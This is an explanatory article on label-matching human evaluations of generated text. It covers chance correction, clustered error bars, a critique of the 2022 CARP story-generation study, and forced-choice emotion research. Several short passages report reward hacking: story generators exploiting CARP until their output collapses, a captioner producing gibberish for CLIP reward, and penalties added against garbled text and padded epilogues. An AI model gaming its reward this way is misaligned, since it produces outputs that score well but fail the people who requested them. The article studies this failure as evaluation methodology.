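# Label-matching human studies as evidence that generated text satisfies a stated preference

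## How a label-matching study works

A label-matching study tests whether generated text shows the attribute a researcher requested, such as an emotion, a personality or a point of style. The researcher hides the requested attribute from the readers. Each reader picks from a list the attribute they think the text should have, and the researcher reports the share of correct picks. Such studies belong to the field of controllable text generation, which the survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes as producing text that is good in general and also meets a specific demand, such as imitating a particular writing style.

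Suppose a researcher gives a language model the instruction "sad" and the opening words "When Daniel got home", and the model completes the paragraph. A rater who has not seen the instruction reads the paragraph and chooses one of four answers: sad, afraid, angry, or cheerful. The answer scores 1 if it is "sad" and 0 otherwise.

In this example, "sad" is the conditioning label and the three wrong answers are the distractors. The requester is the person whose preference the text should satisfy. In an experiment, the researcher usually stands in for the requester.

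### Giving the generator a label

Conditioning means making the generator's output depend on the label. Belz and Thomson (2024), in *HEDS 3.0*, a standard questionnaire for documenting human evaluations of generated text, call an input with this job a "control feature", and their examples are positive stance, formality and author style. Researchers condition a generator in several ways:

- In prompting, they write the label into the instruction and leave the model itself unchanged.
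- In fine-tuning with a reward, they adjust the model's parameters so that it more often produces text that a scoring function rates highly.
- In steering, they use a classifier (a program that estimates whether a text has the attribute) to raise the probability of next words that fit the label.

*A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2025) compares twelve systems that use these and related methods, some in combination.

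### Match rate and chance

In a small study that extends the example, the model writes 16 paragraphs, four for each label, and five raters read all of them, which makes 80 judgments. The raters pick the conditioning label 48 times, so the match rate is 48/80, or 60%. A confusion matrix shows which answers the raters gave the other 32 times, with a row for each conditioning label and a column for each answer.

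| Conditioning label | Picked sad | Picked afraid | Picked angry | Picked cheerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 11 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Afraid | 8 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Angry | 3 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Cheerful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

The raters recognise cheerful texts 85% of the time but often confuse sad with afraid, which accounts for 15 of the 32 errors. The overall accuracy of 60% doesn't show this difference. It also depends on the list of labels, and replacing "afraid" with "bored" would probably raise it even if the paragraphs stayed the same.

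The chance baseline is the match rate to expect if the texts carried no information about their labels. With k possible answers and uniform guessing, it is 1/k, or 25% here. If every label has the same number of texts, 1/k also holds for raters who favour one answer, since someone who always answers "sad" is right on a quarter of the paragraphs. With unequal numbers, favouring one answer can change the expected match rate. If half of the paragraphs were labelled "sad", the same rater would score 50%.

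An opening can also make text fit a label without any instruction. For example, a paragraph that begins at a graveside will probably be sad. To measure this effect, researchers use an unconditioned control, in which they generate text from the same openings without the label, then score it as if it had one. If raters "match" 35% of those texts, the practical baseline is 35%, regardless of 1/k.

To compare studies with lists of different lengths, one can correct the match rate a for chance:

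(a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

The formula assumes that the rater recognises the label in a share p of the judgments and guesses uniformly in the rest. Then a = p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for p gives the expression above. In the example, p is (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.47. The same 60% match rate would give 0.20 with two labels on the list and 0.56 with ten. A score of 0 means the rater did no better than chance, and 1 means every judgment matched. Real raters rarely either know the label or guess blindly (they may rule out "cheerful" and hesitate between the rest), so p is better read as a rescaled match rate than as the share of texts recognised. If the study has an unconditioned control, its match rate can replace 1/k. A control match rate of 35% would lower the score in the example to 0.38.

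Chance accuracy is easy to misjudge when a study averages over several attributes. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) generated reviews with four attributes at once: sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense. Three of these had two options and one had five, so the chance baseline was about 42.5%. One of their methods successfully adjusted the internal code that steers the generator, a short list of numbers, until the model's own classifiers detected the right attributes in it. Yet when separate classifiers judged the finished text, accuracy across four models was between 41.5% and 46.9%, which is near chance. Checking only the code would have suggested excellent control, and 46.9% might have looked like partial success without the baseline.

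Averaging can also make a system look better than it is in another way. Lorandi and Belz asked systems for texts with a given sentiment (two values) and topic (four values). One system, Multi CTG, got the sentiment right in 50.1% of texts and the topic in 24.9%. These are about the rates expected by chance, so it showed no control, yet the average of the two is 37.5%. It got both right in 12.5% of texts, which is also the chance rate. A better system, Prior CTG, averaged 75.2% and got both right in 53.9% of texts. A requester who wants a cheerful article about sport presumably cares about the share of texts with both right.

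### Sampling error, and why it is usually too small

Another 16 paragraphs would give a somewhat different match rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual standard error for a proportion a, √(a(1 − a)/n), where n is the number of independent observations. With a = 0.60 and n = 80, the standard error is 0.055. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 49% to 71%, or from 0.32 to 0.61 on the chance-corrected scale.

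The 80 judgments are not independent, because they concern only 16 paragraphs. If one paragraph contains a funeral, all five raters will probably pick "sad" for it, and four of those picks add little information. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation between scores in the same group. For groups of equal size m, this amounts to multiplying the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two scores in the same group. With five raters per text and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3, and the interval widens to between 41% and 79%. If the raters always agreed, the study would effectively have 16 observations, and the interval would run from 36% to 84%. That is still above chance, but too wide to distinguish a 60% generator from a 75% one. The correction can be large in practice. On one reading-comprehension test where many questions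 share a passage, Miller found a clustered standard error about three times the simple one.

Judgments from the same rater are also correlated. One person may take any mention of loss as sadness, and that habit affects all 16 of their picks. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how ignoring this correlation affects significance tests. They collected ratings of machine-written summaries from 60 people per task, estimated how much raters and documents differ, and then simulated studies in which all the systems were equally good. A standard test at the 5% level should find a false difference in 5% of such studies. With 100 documents, three judgments per summary and only three raters in total, it found one in about 40%. Their data were seven-point ratings rather than label picks, so the 40% figure does not apply directly to label-matching studies, but ignoring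 the correlation produces extra false differences there too.

Three raters is also the typical panel size. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 recent papers in which people judged long generated texts, and found a median of three annotators and 170 samples among the papers that gave these figures. Only 9% reported any statistical metrics, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample size. A match rate reported alone from a small panel should therefore be given a wider interval than the number of judgments suggests. Steen and Markert recommend statistical models with separate terms for raters and documents, and the software library in *evalci* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole clusters instead of single judgments. Using more raters also helps, because three people provide little information about raters in general, whatever the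 statistical method.

### Ratings and pairwise choices

Label matching is one of three common ways to collect readers' judgments of text. In label matching, the reader chooses which label fits the text. In a Likert rating, the reader scores how much of a quality the text has on a fixed scale. For example, *C³TG* (2025), a paper on controlling several attributes at once, had evaluators score from 1 to 5 how well each text reflected its intended attributes. In a pairwise preference, the reader chooses which of two texts is better on a named criterion.

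In the HEDS questionnaire, the standard terms are "direct quality estimation" for rating a text, "relative quality estimation" for choosing between texts, and "output classification or labelling" for sorting texts into categories. These terms appear in the completed form in *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a benchmark for Quebec French. Mei and colleagues found pairwise comparison and Likert scales each in 22% of papers, and categorisation, which includes label matching, in 13%.

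Choosing a label, rating a text and comparing two texts can give different results. Every rater might label a dull paragraph about Daniel's dead goldfish "sad", since nothing else on the list comes close, but give it 2 out of 5 for sadness and prefer almost any other sad paragraph. Once every rater thinks "sad" is the best of the four labels, the match rate is at its maximum, and better writing can't raise it. A rating can reflect further improvement, but it depends on what each rater means by a 4. A pairwise choice avoids the scale but doesn't show whether either text is any good.

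### Measures of control do not line up

Much research on controlled generation uses a classifier instead of a human rater and reports a match rate, the percentage of texts that the classifier assigns to the intended label. The published rates are hard to compare. Lorandi and Belz point to three papers on controlling sentiment, each of which used a different dataset (books, a set of short prompts, and web text) and a different classifier. The choice of classifier alone can change the result considerably. One classifier found the intended sentiment in 97.6% of texts from a system called GeDi, while another found it in 81.0% of the same texts.

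Lorandi and Belz then evaluated all twelve systems with the same data and classifiers. They could compare eight pairs of new and original scores, covering six of the systems. The correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. DExperts fell from 95.4% in its original paper to 50.5% for two-way sentiment, while CAT-PAW rose from 49.1% to 76.5% for topic.

Some of this gap may have nothing to do with measurement. In an earlier paper, *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, Lorandi and Belz (2024) reran Multi CTG with its developers' own code and scoring script and got 84.9% for sentiment and 84.5% for topic, close to the published results. In the later comparison, the same system scored exactly at chance. New prompts and classifiers could lower a score, but a fall from 85% to chance looks more like a run in which the generator never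 received the label. DExperts' score of 50.5% may have the same explanation. Almost none of the scores in the 2024 rerun matched the originals exactly, and the original paper named a different toxicity measure from the one in the shared script. But with the measure fixed, every ranking of one system above another held up.

Two human evaluations that both report "fluency" do not necessarily measure the same aspect of quality (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025, *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*). *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation and found researchers applying general-purpose automatic metrics without specifying which quality the metrics should measure. It also found that the share of papers using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, when 46%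 used a language model as judge. A large part of a label-matching study's appeal is that it has a definite right answer.

A pick counts as correct if it matches the label the researcher typed in, so a correct pick shows only that raters can tell what the requester asked for, not that the text satisfies the request. If the paragraph reads "Daniel was sad. He had never been so sad", all five raters will pick "sad", but a requester who wanted to be moved will ask for another paragraph. This is keyword leakage, in which words copied from the label, or closely tied to it, let raters answer without judging whether the text conveys the requested quality. Conversely, a restrained paragraph in which Daniel lays the table for two and then puts one plate back might be just what the requester had in mind, even if half the raters pick "afraid".

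## The 2022 study of stories written to a stated criterion

*Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues, October 2022) presents a match rate as evidence of preference. The researchers trained small language models to write stories with a stated property, such as vivid imagery or a morally good main character. Twenty-five people then read the stories and picked the property from a list. Readers picked the intended property most often for the best of the trained models. The abstract calls this model "preferred over a LLM 20x as large", although no participant had compared two stories or said which one they liked.

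The models are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The study's design is still worth examining because the program that trained the story models did much the same task as the human raters.

### How CARP scores a story against a critique

That program was CARP (Contrastive Authoring and Reviewing Pairing), which estimates how well a comment fits a passage of fiction. In *Cut the CARP*, Matiana, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained it on about 1.38 million pairs, each a passage and a reader's critique of it. Critics often quote the passage, so a model could pair the two by shared words alone. To prevent this, the researchers masked quotations of four or more words and replaced names with generic ones.

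CARP has two encoders, one for passages and one for critiques. Each turns its text into a list of 2,048 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow of length 1. The similarity s of a passage and a critique is the cosine of the angle between their arrows: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. Training uses batches of 2,048 pairs. For passage i, the model turns its similarities to all the critiques in the batch into probabilities:

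P(critique j | passage i) = exp(τ·s_ij) / Σ_k exp(τ·s_ik)

Here τ is a scaling factor that the model also learns. The loss is −log P(critique i | passage i), combined with the same term for matching a critique to its passage. It falls when passage i moves towards its own critique or away from the other 2,047. CARP therefore learns by label matching with a very long list of distractors. On 1,000 held-out pairs, the largest version found the right partner 17.6% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing if all 1,000 were on the list.

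To score a story on a new criterion with CARP, a user writes the criterion as a critique, such as "This is really exciting", and computes its similarity to the story. Matiana and colleagues checked these scores against the choices of 200 people, who picked fitting critiques from a list of nine. CARP came closer to their choices than several versions of GPT-J, a general language model with 6 billion parameters. The check covered only seven stories.

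### From a score to a reward

Castricato and colleagues started from GPT-2-750M, a language model with 750 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday events. They then trained a separate copy for each criterion by reinforcement learning:

1. The model receives the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of a held-out story.
2. It writes a continuation of up to 60 tokens.
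3. CARP computes the similarity between the continuation and the criterion, and this is the reward.
4. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the model so that continuations with high rewards become more likely.

With similarity as the only goal, the model might drift into gibberish that CARP happens to score highly. The reward therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If π is the model in training and π₀ the original, the total is roughly

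R = s(story, criterion) − β Σ_t [log π(x_t) − log π₀(x_t)]

where x_t is the t-th token, each probability depends on the tokens before it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

This worked unevenly. For some criteria the generator learned to exploit CARP and its output collapsed, and for others it learned nothing. The researchers attributed this to CARP giving many mid-range scores, so that a fitting continuation scores only slightly higher than a poor one.

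The researchers' remedy, CARP CoOp, replaces the written criterion with a label from a short list. To find candidate labels, they ran a clustering algorithm on the critiques' vectors. It found 91 clusters, and about half of the critiques fell outside all of them. The researchers read samples from each cluster, named it by hand, merged duplicates and dropped the unclear ones. They kept six for the experiment: family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting. They then gave each passage the label of the cluster closest to its critique. This is a "pseudo-label", because nobody had read the passage to assign it.

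They tuned CARP to predict the label from the passage, using 1,000 passages per label. The tuned model replaces the English critique with a learned prompt for each label, a series of vectors that need not correspond to real words. This technique is called Context Optimization (CoOp). The model turns a story's similarities to the six prompts into probabilities, and the reward depends on the probability of the requested label. If that label is fighting, a generator can raise its reward by making the story more similar to the fighting prompt or less similar to the other five.

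The clusters group critiques by topic, and a critique can discuss something without praising it. "Could use more visual imagery" was one of the nine critiques in the 2021 check, and an automatic classifier rated only 32% of the critiques in CARP's training data as positive. Some passages may have received the label "imagery" because a reader complained about the description. If so, the reward is higher for passages that attract comments about imagery, including unfavourable ones.

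CARP's training data had no comments on characters' morals, so a second version of CARP CoOp needed other data for its labels of good, neutral and evil. The researchers had GPT-J write story segments based on the Moral Stories dataset and then classify them, which gave 17,157 labelled examples. GPT-J's classifications therefore determine what counts as a good character in this half of the study.

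### The match rates

The study compared four systems: GPT-2 steered by GeDi, an older control method; GPT-NeoX-20B (NeoX), a 20-billion-parameter language model given the criterion in its prompt; GPT-2 trained with plain CARP; and GPT-2 trained with CARP CoOp. Pairing each system with each of nine labels gave 36 generators, each of which produced 20 story segments.

The participants came from Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, and each read 44 segments drawn at random. For each segment, they chose a label from either the six topics or the three character alignments. The researchers kept the two lists apart because stories about good characters often involve family and stories about bad ones often involve accidents.

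They report only the raw match rates. The corrected columns below are calculated from those rates with the chance-correction formula given earlier.

| System | Topics (6 labels) | Topics, corrected | Alignment (3 labels) | Alignment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 0.371 | 0.25 | 0.561 | 0.34 |
| NeoX | 0.489 | 0.39 | 0.460 | 0.19 |
| CARP | 0.533 | 0.44 | 0.506 | 0.26 |
| CARP CoOp | 0.615 | 0.54 | 0.675 | 0.51 |

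Chance is 33% for alignment and 17% for topics. After correction for chance, CARP CoOp scores slightly higher on topics than on alignment, although its raw rate is higher for alignment. The correction matters more for NeoX, whose raw rates are three points apart but whose corrected score for topics is twice its score for alignment.

It is unclear whether participants chose from six topics or eight. The paper says six, but its chart of topic results also includes romance and horror, with a note that CARP CoOp has no results for these two. If there were eight, chance would be 12.5% and CARP CoOp's corrected topic score would be 0.56. The averages for the other three systems might also include the two topics that CARP CoOp never attempted.

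The paper gives no standard errors, but one can estimate them. Twenty-five people reading 44 segments each make 1,100 judgments. If these were spread evenly over the 36 generators, each system received about 183 topic judgments and 92 alignment judgments. Treating the judgments as independent, the standard error of the difference between two match rates is √(a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₂(1 − a₂)/n₂). This gives:

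- On topics, CARP CoOp leads NeoX by 0.126, or 2.4 standard errors, and plain CARP by 0.082, or 1.6.
- On alignment, it leads GeDi by 0.114, or 1.6 standard errors, plain CARP by 2.4 and NeoX by 3.0.

At the usual threshold of 1.96, the lead over NeoX is statistically significant on both lists. The leads over GeDi on alignment and over plain CARP on topics could be due to chance.

These estimates are probably too generous. The 720 segments averaged about 1.5 readers each, and a random draw gives some segments several readers and others none. If two readings of the same segment correlate at 0.5, the gap between CARP CoOp and NeoX on topics shrinks from 2.4 standard errors to about 1.9. Any romance and horror segments among the 44 would reduce the counts further.

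Castricato and colleagues also report an average agreement between raters of 0.74, with about 0.77 for three of the systems, including NeoX, and 0.62 for GeDi. They don't define the measure. If it is the share of raters who gave the same answer, raters must often have agreed on a label other than the requested one for NeoX's stories, because fewer than half of the picks for those stories matched the request. Agreement would then show that the stories were easy to classify, but not that they were what the requester had asked for.

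Agreement was only 0.58 for imagery, compared with about 0.75 for the other labels. The researchers attributed this to the complexity of the task. Another likely reason is that imagery concerns how a passage is written, while the other five topics concern its content, so a vividly described fight fits two labels.

### What the baselines can show

The study's best argument is its comparison with NeoX, which had more than twenty times as many parameters as GPT-2. NeoX also received the criterion in its prompt, while the trained copies of GPT-2 received only the opening tokens of a story. Even so, stories from CARP CoOp's generators were easier to recognise on every topic except religion. Castricato and colleagues conclude that a large model is not guaranteed to follow a criterion in its prompt.

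In the appendix, one "neutral" story by NeoX breaks off into a multiple-choice question about the protagonist's attitude, and a "good" one turns into hyphenated nonsense about a pig and a carpenter's shoe. NeoX was a base model, trained to continue text rather than follow instructions, so it may have continued an instruction about a character's morals as if it were the start of an exam paper.

Prompting has worked better with instruction-tuned models, which developers train to do what a prompt asks. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) compared plain prompting of these models with four methods that steer the choice of words. In one task, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral Instruct had to continue ROCStories in an exciting way, and annotators rated the results from 1 to 10. Prompting with two examples scored 7.55, and the best steering method scored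 7.03. The comparison did not include reward training like CARP's, but it suggests that NeoX's failures are weak evidence about prompting in general.

The same model scored 6.76 when it was not asked for excitement. The 2022 study has no such unconditioned control. Nobody rated stories that GPT-2 wrote before the reward training, so it is unclear how many matches for "family" came from CARP and how many came from training on everyday stories, in which families are presumably common.

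The GeDi baseline has a different weakness. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, steer a large model with a smaller one that estimates, for every possible next word, how likely the text is to be on topic if that word comes next. The steered probabilities are

P(next word) ∝ P_GPT-2(next word) × P(topic | text so far, next word)^ω

with ω above 1 to strengthen the effect. They trained the topic version on four kinds of news: world, sports, business, and science and technology. It can attempt other topics from a single keyword, though less reliably after longer openings.

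None of the six story topics is among the four GeDi was trained on, so its score of 0.371 reflects its performance on topics outside its training. It does much better on its training topics. Krause and colleagues had people rate texts from 1 to 5 for relevance to a topic, and guided texts about sport scored 3.81, against 1.31 for unguided GPT-2. In Lorandi and Belz's comparison, 84% of GeDi's texts matched the requested news topic, against 53% for a prompted LLaMa2 70B Chat. That comparison somewhat favors GeDi, because its guide and the classifiers that judged its texts were trained on the same news dataset.

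In the alignment half of the 2022 study, the researchers trained GeDi on the labels used in the test, which they had not done in the topic half, and it rose from last place to second. They trained CARP CoOp on the labels in both halves and NeoX in neither. GeDi trailed CARP CoOp by 0.24 on topics and 0.11 on alignment, so a good part of the topic gap may be due to this difference in training.

### Identified or preferred

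The claim that people preferred CARP CoOp's stories seems to come from an ambiguous word. Castricato and colleagues use "preference" to mean the criterion a story is written to, such as "imagery", and ask raters to choose "which preference from a list" describes a story. They then report that a system whose criteria raters identified more often "is preferred". A reader of the abstract will take this to mean that raters liked the system's stories more, when it means that they recognized its criteria more often.

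The test also covers less than the introduction describes. The introduction's examples of what a user might want include "having well formed characters" and "having a sophisticated plot twist". These are judgments of quality, since a story can attempt a plot twist and fail. Plot twists even had their own cluster among the critiques. Yet five of the six labels in the topic test name subject matter, which a badly written story can also match.

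The training could not have taught the difference either. Its reward, the CARP CoOp score, measures how much better the requested label fits a story than the others on a list, and the participants chose from what appears to be the same list. Because they had never seen CARP's scores, their picks are still independent evidence that what CARP CoOp classifies as fighting looks like fighting to a human reader. But if a generator learns to write bad fight scenes that are easy to recognize as fights, both the reward and the match rate will be high.

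*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) shows how much the two can differ. It describes a captioning model trained on the similarity score of CLIP, the image-and-text model on which CARP is based. The researchers then used a version of CLIP to find each image from its caption, which is again a matching test. The right image ranked first for 42.5% of the generated captions but only 29.5% of those written by people.

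The machine's captions had a higher matching score than the human ones, but one of them ends in "motion position area motionn". On BLEU-4, which counts word sequences shared with human captions, the model scored 6.2, against 38.2 for a model trained to resemble those captions. The researchers had to add a reward for grammar, which lowered the matching score to 35.8%. They ran a separate pairwise test to find out which captions people preferred. People chose those from the model with the grammar reward in 51% of comparisons and those from the model trained on human captions in 31%, with the rest tied.

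The choice of topics probably raised the match rates too. Castricato and colleagues picked the six because they were dissimilar, and therefore call their results an "upper-bound" of sorts. The appendix names more than fifty clusters, including war and soldiers, guns and bombs, crimes, and murder. If the list had included those beside "fighting", raters would surely have matched fewer of the fight scenes.

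### The homeless man in the "good" stories

Reading the stories gives a better idea of how much a match meant. The appendix prints ten that the plain CARP generator wrote for a "good" character. Four feature a homeless man, and in a fifth the narrator takes a dog to a homeless shelter after it has apparently died.

In two of the four stories, someone gives the man food or money. In another, he sits among the trees looking miserable until a car causes a scare. In the last, a coat goes missing and he dies. "Good" was also the only alignment on which plain CARP beat NeoX.

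A rater who has to choose between good, neutral and evil will pick "good" for a story in which someone feeds a homeless man. That match shows that the story contains an act of charity, which is part of what the requester wanted. A match on the story with the coat would show much less, perhaps only that raters associate homelessness with kindness. A requester who ordered ten stories would also notice that the generator keeps returning to the same idea, which no single match can reveal. Participants saw segments drawn at random from all the generators, so repetition did not lower a generator's score, and one that wrote the same recognisable story every time could score 100%.

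CARP CoOp improved on this. None of its ten printed "good" stories features a homeless person. They include a hug, a fond grandfather and a charity that gives free food to children, although one is about a frightened cat that goes back to sleep.

Obvious words also gave away some answers. Of the five "evil" stories from plain CARP, three contain the word "evil", and two of those open by saying that the story is about an evil clown or an evil man. Measuring word overlap with the label would catch these but miss the homeless men. These giveaways evidently didn't determine the result, since plain CARP failed to beat NeoX on "evil".

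Five of the eight CARP CoOp "fighting" stories contain "punched" and the other three contain "swung", though one of those describes an axe swung at a tree. This is hardly a leak, because someone who asks for a story about fighting would expect punches. All these counts cover at most half of the 20 stories that each generator wrote, so they are only a rough guide to the rest.

Later work on stories tests preference more directly. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model gives the preferred story the highest score among four written for the same premise. Language models did most of the ranking for the 1,133 test items, while people checked the rankings and chose the preferred story themselves where the models strongly disagreed. The best existing model reached 66.3% and the paper's own model reached 75.0%, while several published reward models scored below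 the 25% expected by chance.

Generators can exploit a reward based on preference too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists penalties that had to be added during its creative-writing training, including penalties for garbled text, for stories that run past 2,500 words through repeated epilogues, and for sentimental summaries after the plot has ended. Label matching would probably not have detected the epilogues, because a story about friendship is still easy to recognise as one when it has three epilogues.

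## How the list of answers changes the result in emotion experiments

Psychologists ran label-matching studies for decades before anyone tried the method on machine-written stories. They wanted to know whether people everywhere recognise the same emotions in faces. In the usual experiment, a participant looks at a photograph of a face and has to pick one emotion word from a short list, a format called forced choice. The pick is correct if it matches the emotion the actor posed or the researcher predicted. The 2022 story study used the same design, with a paragraph in place of the photograph.

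Psychologists still disagree about whether facial expressions are universal. As part of that debate, they have tested how much of a match rate comes from the face and how much from the list of answers.

### One face, several majorities

In 1993 the psychologist James Russell showed people a face published as an expression of anger and varied the list of answers they could choose from. Most people chose contempt from one list, disgust from a second and frustration from a third. When the list contained both "anger" and "frustration", only 12.5% of people, on average, chose anger.

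Russell concluded that forced choice can produce a consensus on a wrong answer if contempt, disgust and frustration are wrong, and can fail to produce a consensus on the right answer if that answer is anger. This conclusion holds whatever the face really shows. A majority for "disgust" shows that the word fitted better than the others on the list, and a researcher who had run only that version would have had no reason to doubt the result.

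Russell's 1994 review of the cross-cultural research, *Is there universal recognition of emotion from facial expression?*, criticises forced choice and other features of the standard experiment, such as preselected photographs of posed faces. Schiano, Ehrlich and colleagues (2000), who set out to test the critique, add that much of the data came from one collection, mostly black-and-white pictures of a few highly trained actors moving specific facial muscles. Clear examples and a short list of distinct answers both make it easier to get a high match rate.

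Later experiments in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea compared a list with no list at all. Crivelli and colleagues asked islanders to describe photographed expressions in their own words, then had islanders choose from nine written answers for the same five kinds of expression. The answers included "other emotion" and "I do not know". *Facial Expressions of Emotion* (2019), the supplement to a review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, gives the share of people who chose the predicted emotion:

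| Expression | Predicted emotion | Own words | List of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Happiness | 13% | 17% |
| Pouting | Sadness | 16% | 29% |
| Startled | Surprise | 0% | 21% |
| Wrinkled nose | Disgust | 6% | 38% |
| Scowling | Anger | 3% | 13% |

Every rate is higher with the list than with free description. The samples were small, so most of the differences are uncertain, but for disgust the 95% interval rose from 1–21% to 21–57%. Some of the increase may only reflect how strict free description is, since participants have to come up with the predicted word or something close to it.

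The islanders did agree about some of the faces, but not on the predicted emotions. In their own words, 44% described the smiling face as laughing or smiling, and 56% said the person scowling wanted to avoid people. Crivelli and colleagues included both descriptions in the list of answers, where the first got 69% of the picks for the smiling face and the second got 50% for the scowling one. If the list had contained only the usual emotion words, the people who picked these descriptions would have had to choose something else, and many would presumably have picked "happiness" for the smile.

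Smiles have another advantage in many of these experiments, because happiness is often the only pleasant emotion on the list. A participant who can tell only that a face looks pleasant will still choose the right answer. Participants may have chosen "cheerful" for the same reason in the made-up study of Daniel's paragraphs, where it was the only pleasant label.

### Letting people answer "none of these"

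Frank and Stennett (2001), in *The forced choice paradigm and the perception of facial expressions*, tested a remedy by adding the answer "none of these terms are correct" to the list of emotions. Agreement on the predicted labels stayed above chance, and the artificial agreement on wrong labels disappeared. People also chose "none" for a novel expression, so they were willing to use that answer.

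This is good evidence that forced choice doesn't create all of the agreement. Frank and Stennett also found that adding four more emotion words left the pattern of agreement unchanged. That result is compatible with Russell's if the number of added words matters less than how close they are in meaning to the expected answer. "Frustration" is close enough to "anger" that most people who would have chosen "anger" choose it instead. A "none" answer wouldn't prevent this, since someone who sees frustration in the face has no reason to choose "none".

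Other defences of the format are weaker. Limbrecht-Ecklundt and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of forced choice on facial emotion recognition*, showed standard faces to 33 people and found match rates from 68% for fear to 94% for happiness. They concluded that worries about forced choice were unfounded, partly because these rates are far above chance. But Russell's participants also reached majorities on three different answers for the same face. High match rates rule out random guessing, but that was not the main objection to forced choice.

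An opt-out also makes the chance baseline harder to state. With six labels and "none", uniform guessing gives a match rate of 1/7, but raters who can't tell what a text is about should answer "none" instead of guessing. If they all do, the match rate for uninformative texts is zero. If they avoid "none" because it feels like giving up, the rate is about 1/6. An unconditioned control would show which rate is closer to the truth.

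People can match the same face to several labels even when they are allowed to opt out. In another Trobriand experiment, Crivelli and colleagues named a feeling or a social motive and asked participants to point to the matching face. Participants could also pick a card meaning that the face was not there, or say they didn't know. For "happiness", everyone pointed to the smile. For "fear", 39% pointed to the gasping face that Western researchers expect, but 56% chose the same face for "anger" and 69% for "threat". Reporting only the 39% would suggest partial recognition of fear.

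### Choosing by elimination

Someone who judges several faces against the same list can also use their earlier answers to choose a word. If they have already labeled one face angry and another sad, they are less likely to choose those words for the next face. DiGirolamo and Russell (2017), in *The emotion seen in a face can be a methodological artifact*, call this the process of elimination hypothesis. According to the summary in *Facial Expressions of Emotion*, they found that participants more often choose words they have not used on earlier trials, which inflates agreement.

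How much the list of answers changes the result depends on the experiment's design. Suppose a rater reads six stories, knows that each of six labels applies to exactly one, and recognises four. Pairing the remaining two stories and labels at random gets both right or both wrong, so the rater gains one match on average, for an expected score of 83%. If the rater instead guessed from all six labels for each of the last two stories, the expected score would be 72%. The usual correction for chance reduces the 72% to 67%, which is the share the rater recognised, but reduces the 83% only to 80%.

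An unconditioned control wouldn't reveal that elimination raises scores, because elimination helps only raters who already know some of the answers. A rater who recognises nothing and assigns six labels to six stories at random, using each once, would get one of the six right on average, the same as with uniform guessing.

Nelson and Russell (2015) showed that elimination can produce "recognition" of an emotion that doesn't exist. In five studies with 120 children aged 2 to 10, they put a made-up facial expression among familiar ones and asked the children to find the person who felt "pax" or "tolen", both nonsense words. The children picked the made-up face. They also picked it when asked to find fear or jealousy. After only two such trials, the children used the new label for the face without a list, so a forced choice can contaminate a free-description test that follows it.

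Adults do something similar. In *Context Facilitates Performance on a Classic Cross-Cultural Emotion Perception Task*, Hoemann, Crittenden and colleagues (2018) tested people in the United States and China and among the Hadza of Tanzania. They took emotion concepts for which none of the three groups has a single word and invented a vocal sound for each. Participants didn't connect the sounds with these emotions, or with familiar ones such as anger, when they described them freely, but they matched them reliably when given the new words and a set of sounds to choose from. The match rate measured what participants could work out during the task, because the sounds were invented and they couldn't have recognised them.

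These experiments show that elimination can produce a match, but not that it produced any particular match. Matsumoto and Ekman (2004) tested whether elimination explained why observers in 15 studies had consistently labelled the facial expression for contempt as contempt, and found that it did not. They also cite an earlier reply to Russell in which Ekman pointed to free-response experiments.

### Correcting for a favourite answer

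A label can also get a high match rate because raters use it for nearly everything. Wagner (1993), in *On measuring performance in category judgment studies of nonverbal behavior*, looked at papers from 1979 to 1991 that reported results separately for each category. Almost all of them used an unsuitable measure of accuracy, a wrong chance level or a misapplied statistical test. Wagner proposed a replacement, the unbiased hit rate:

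H = A² / (B × C)

For a study of texts, A is the number of times raters correctly chose a label, B is the number of judgments of texts written to fit that label, and C is the number of times raters chose it, rightly or wrongly. H is the product of A/B, the ordinary match rate for the label, and A/C, the share of its uses that were correct. H reaches 1 only if raters always recognise the label and never give it to other texts.

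Suppose one rater reads 60 stories, 20 for each of three labels, and likes to answer "family":

| Conditioning label | Picked family | Picked religion | Picked fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Religion | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Fighting | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total uses | 40 | 8 | 12 |

The match rate is 18/20, or 90%, for family, 35% for religion and 50% for fighting. But the rater said "family" 40 times and was right only 18 times, so the unbiased hit rate for family is 18²/(20 × 40), or 0.41. For religion it is 7²/(20 × 8), or 0.31, and for fighting it is 10²/(20 × 12), or 0.42. Family has by far the highest match rate, but its unbiased hit rate is slightly lower than that of fighting.

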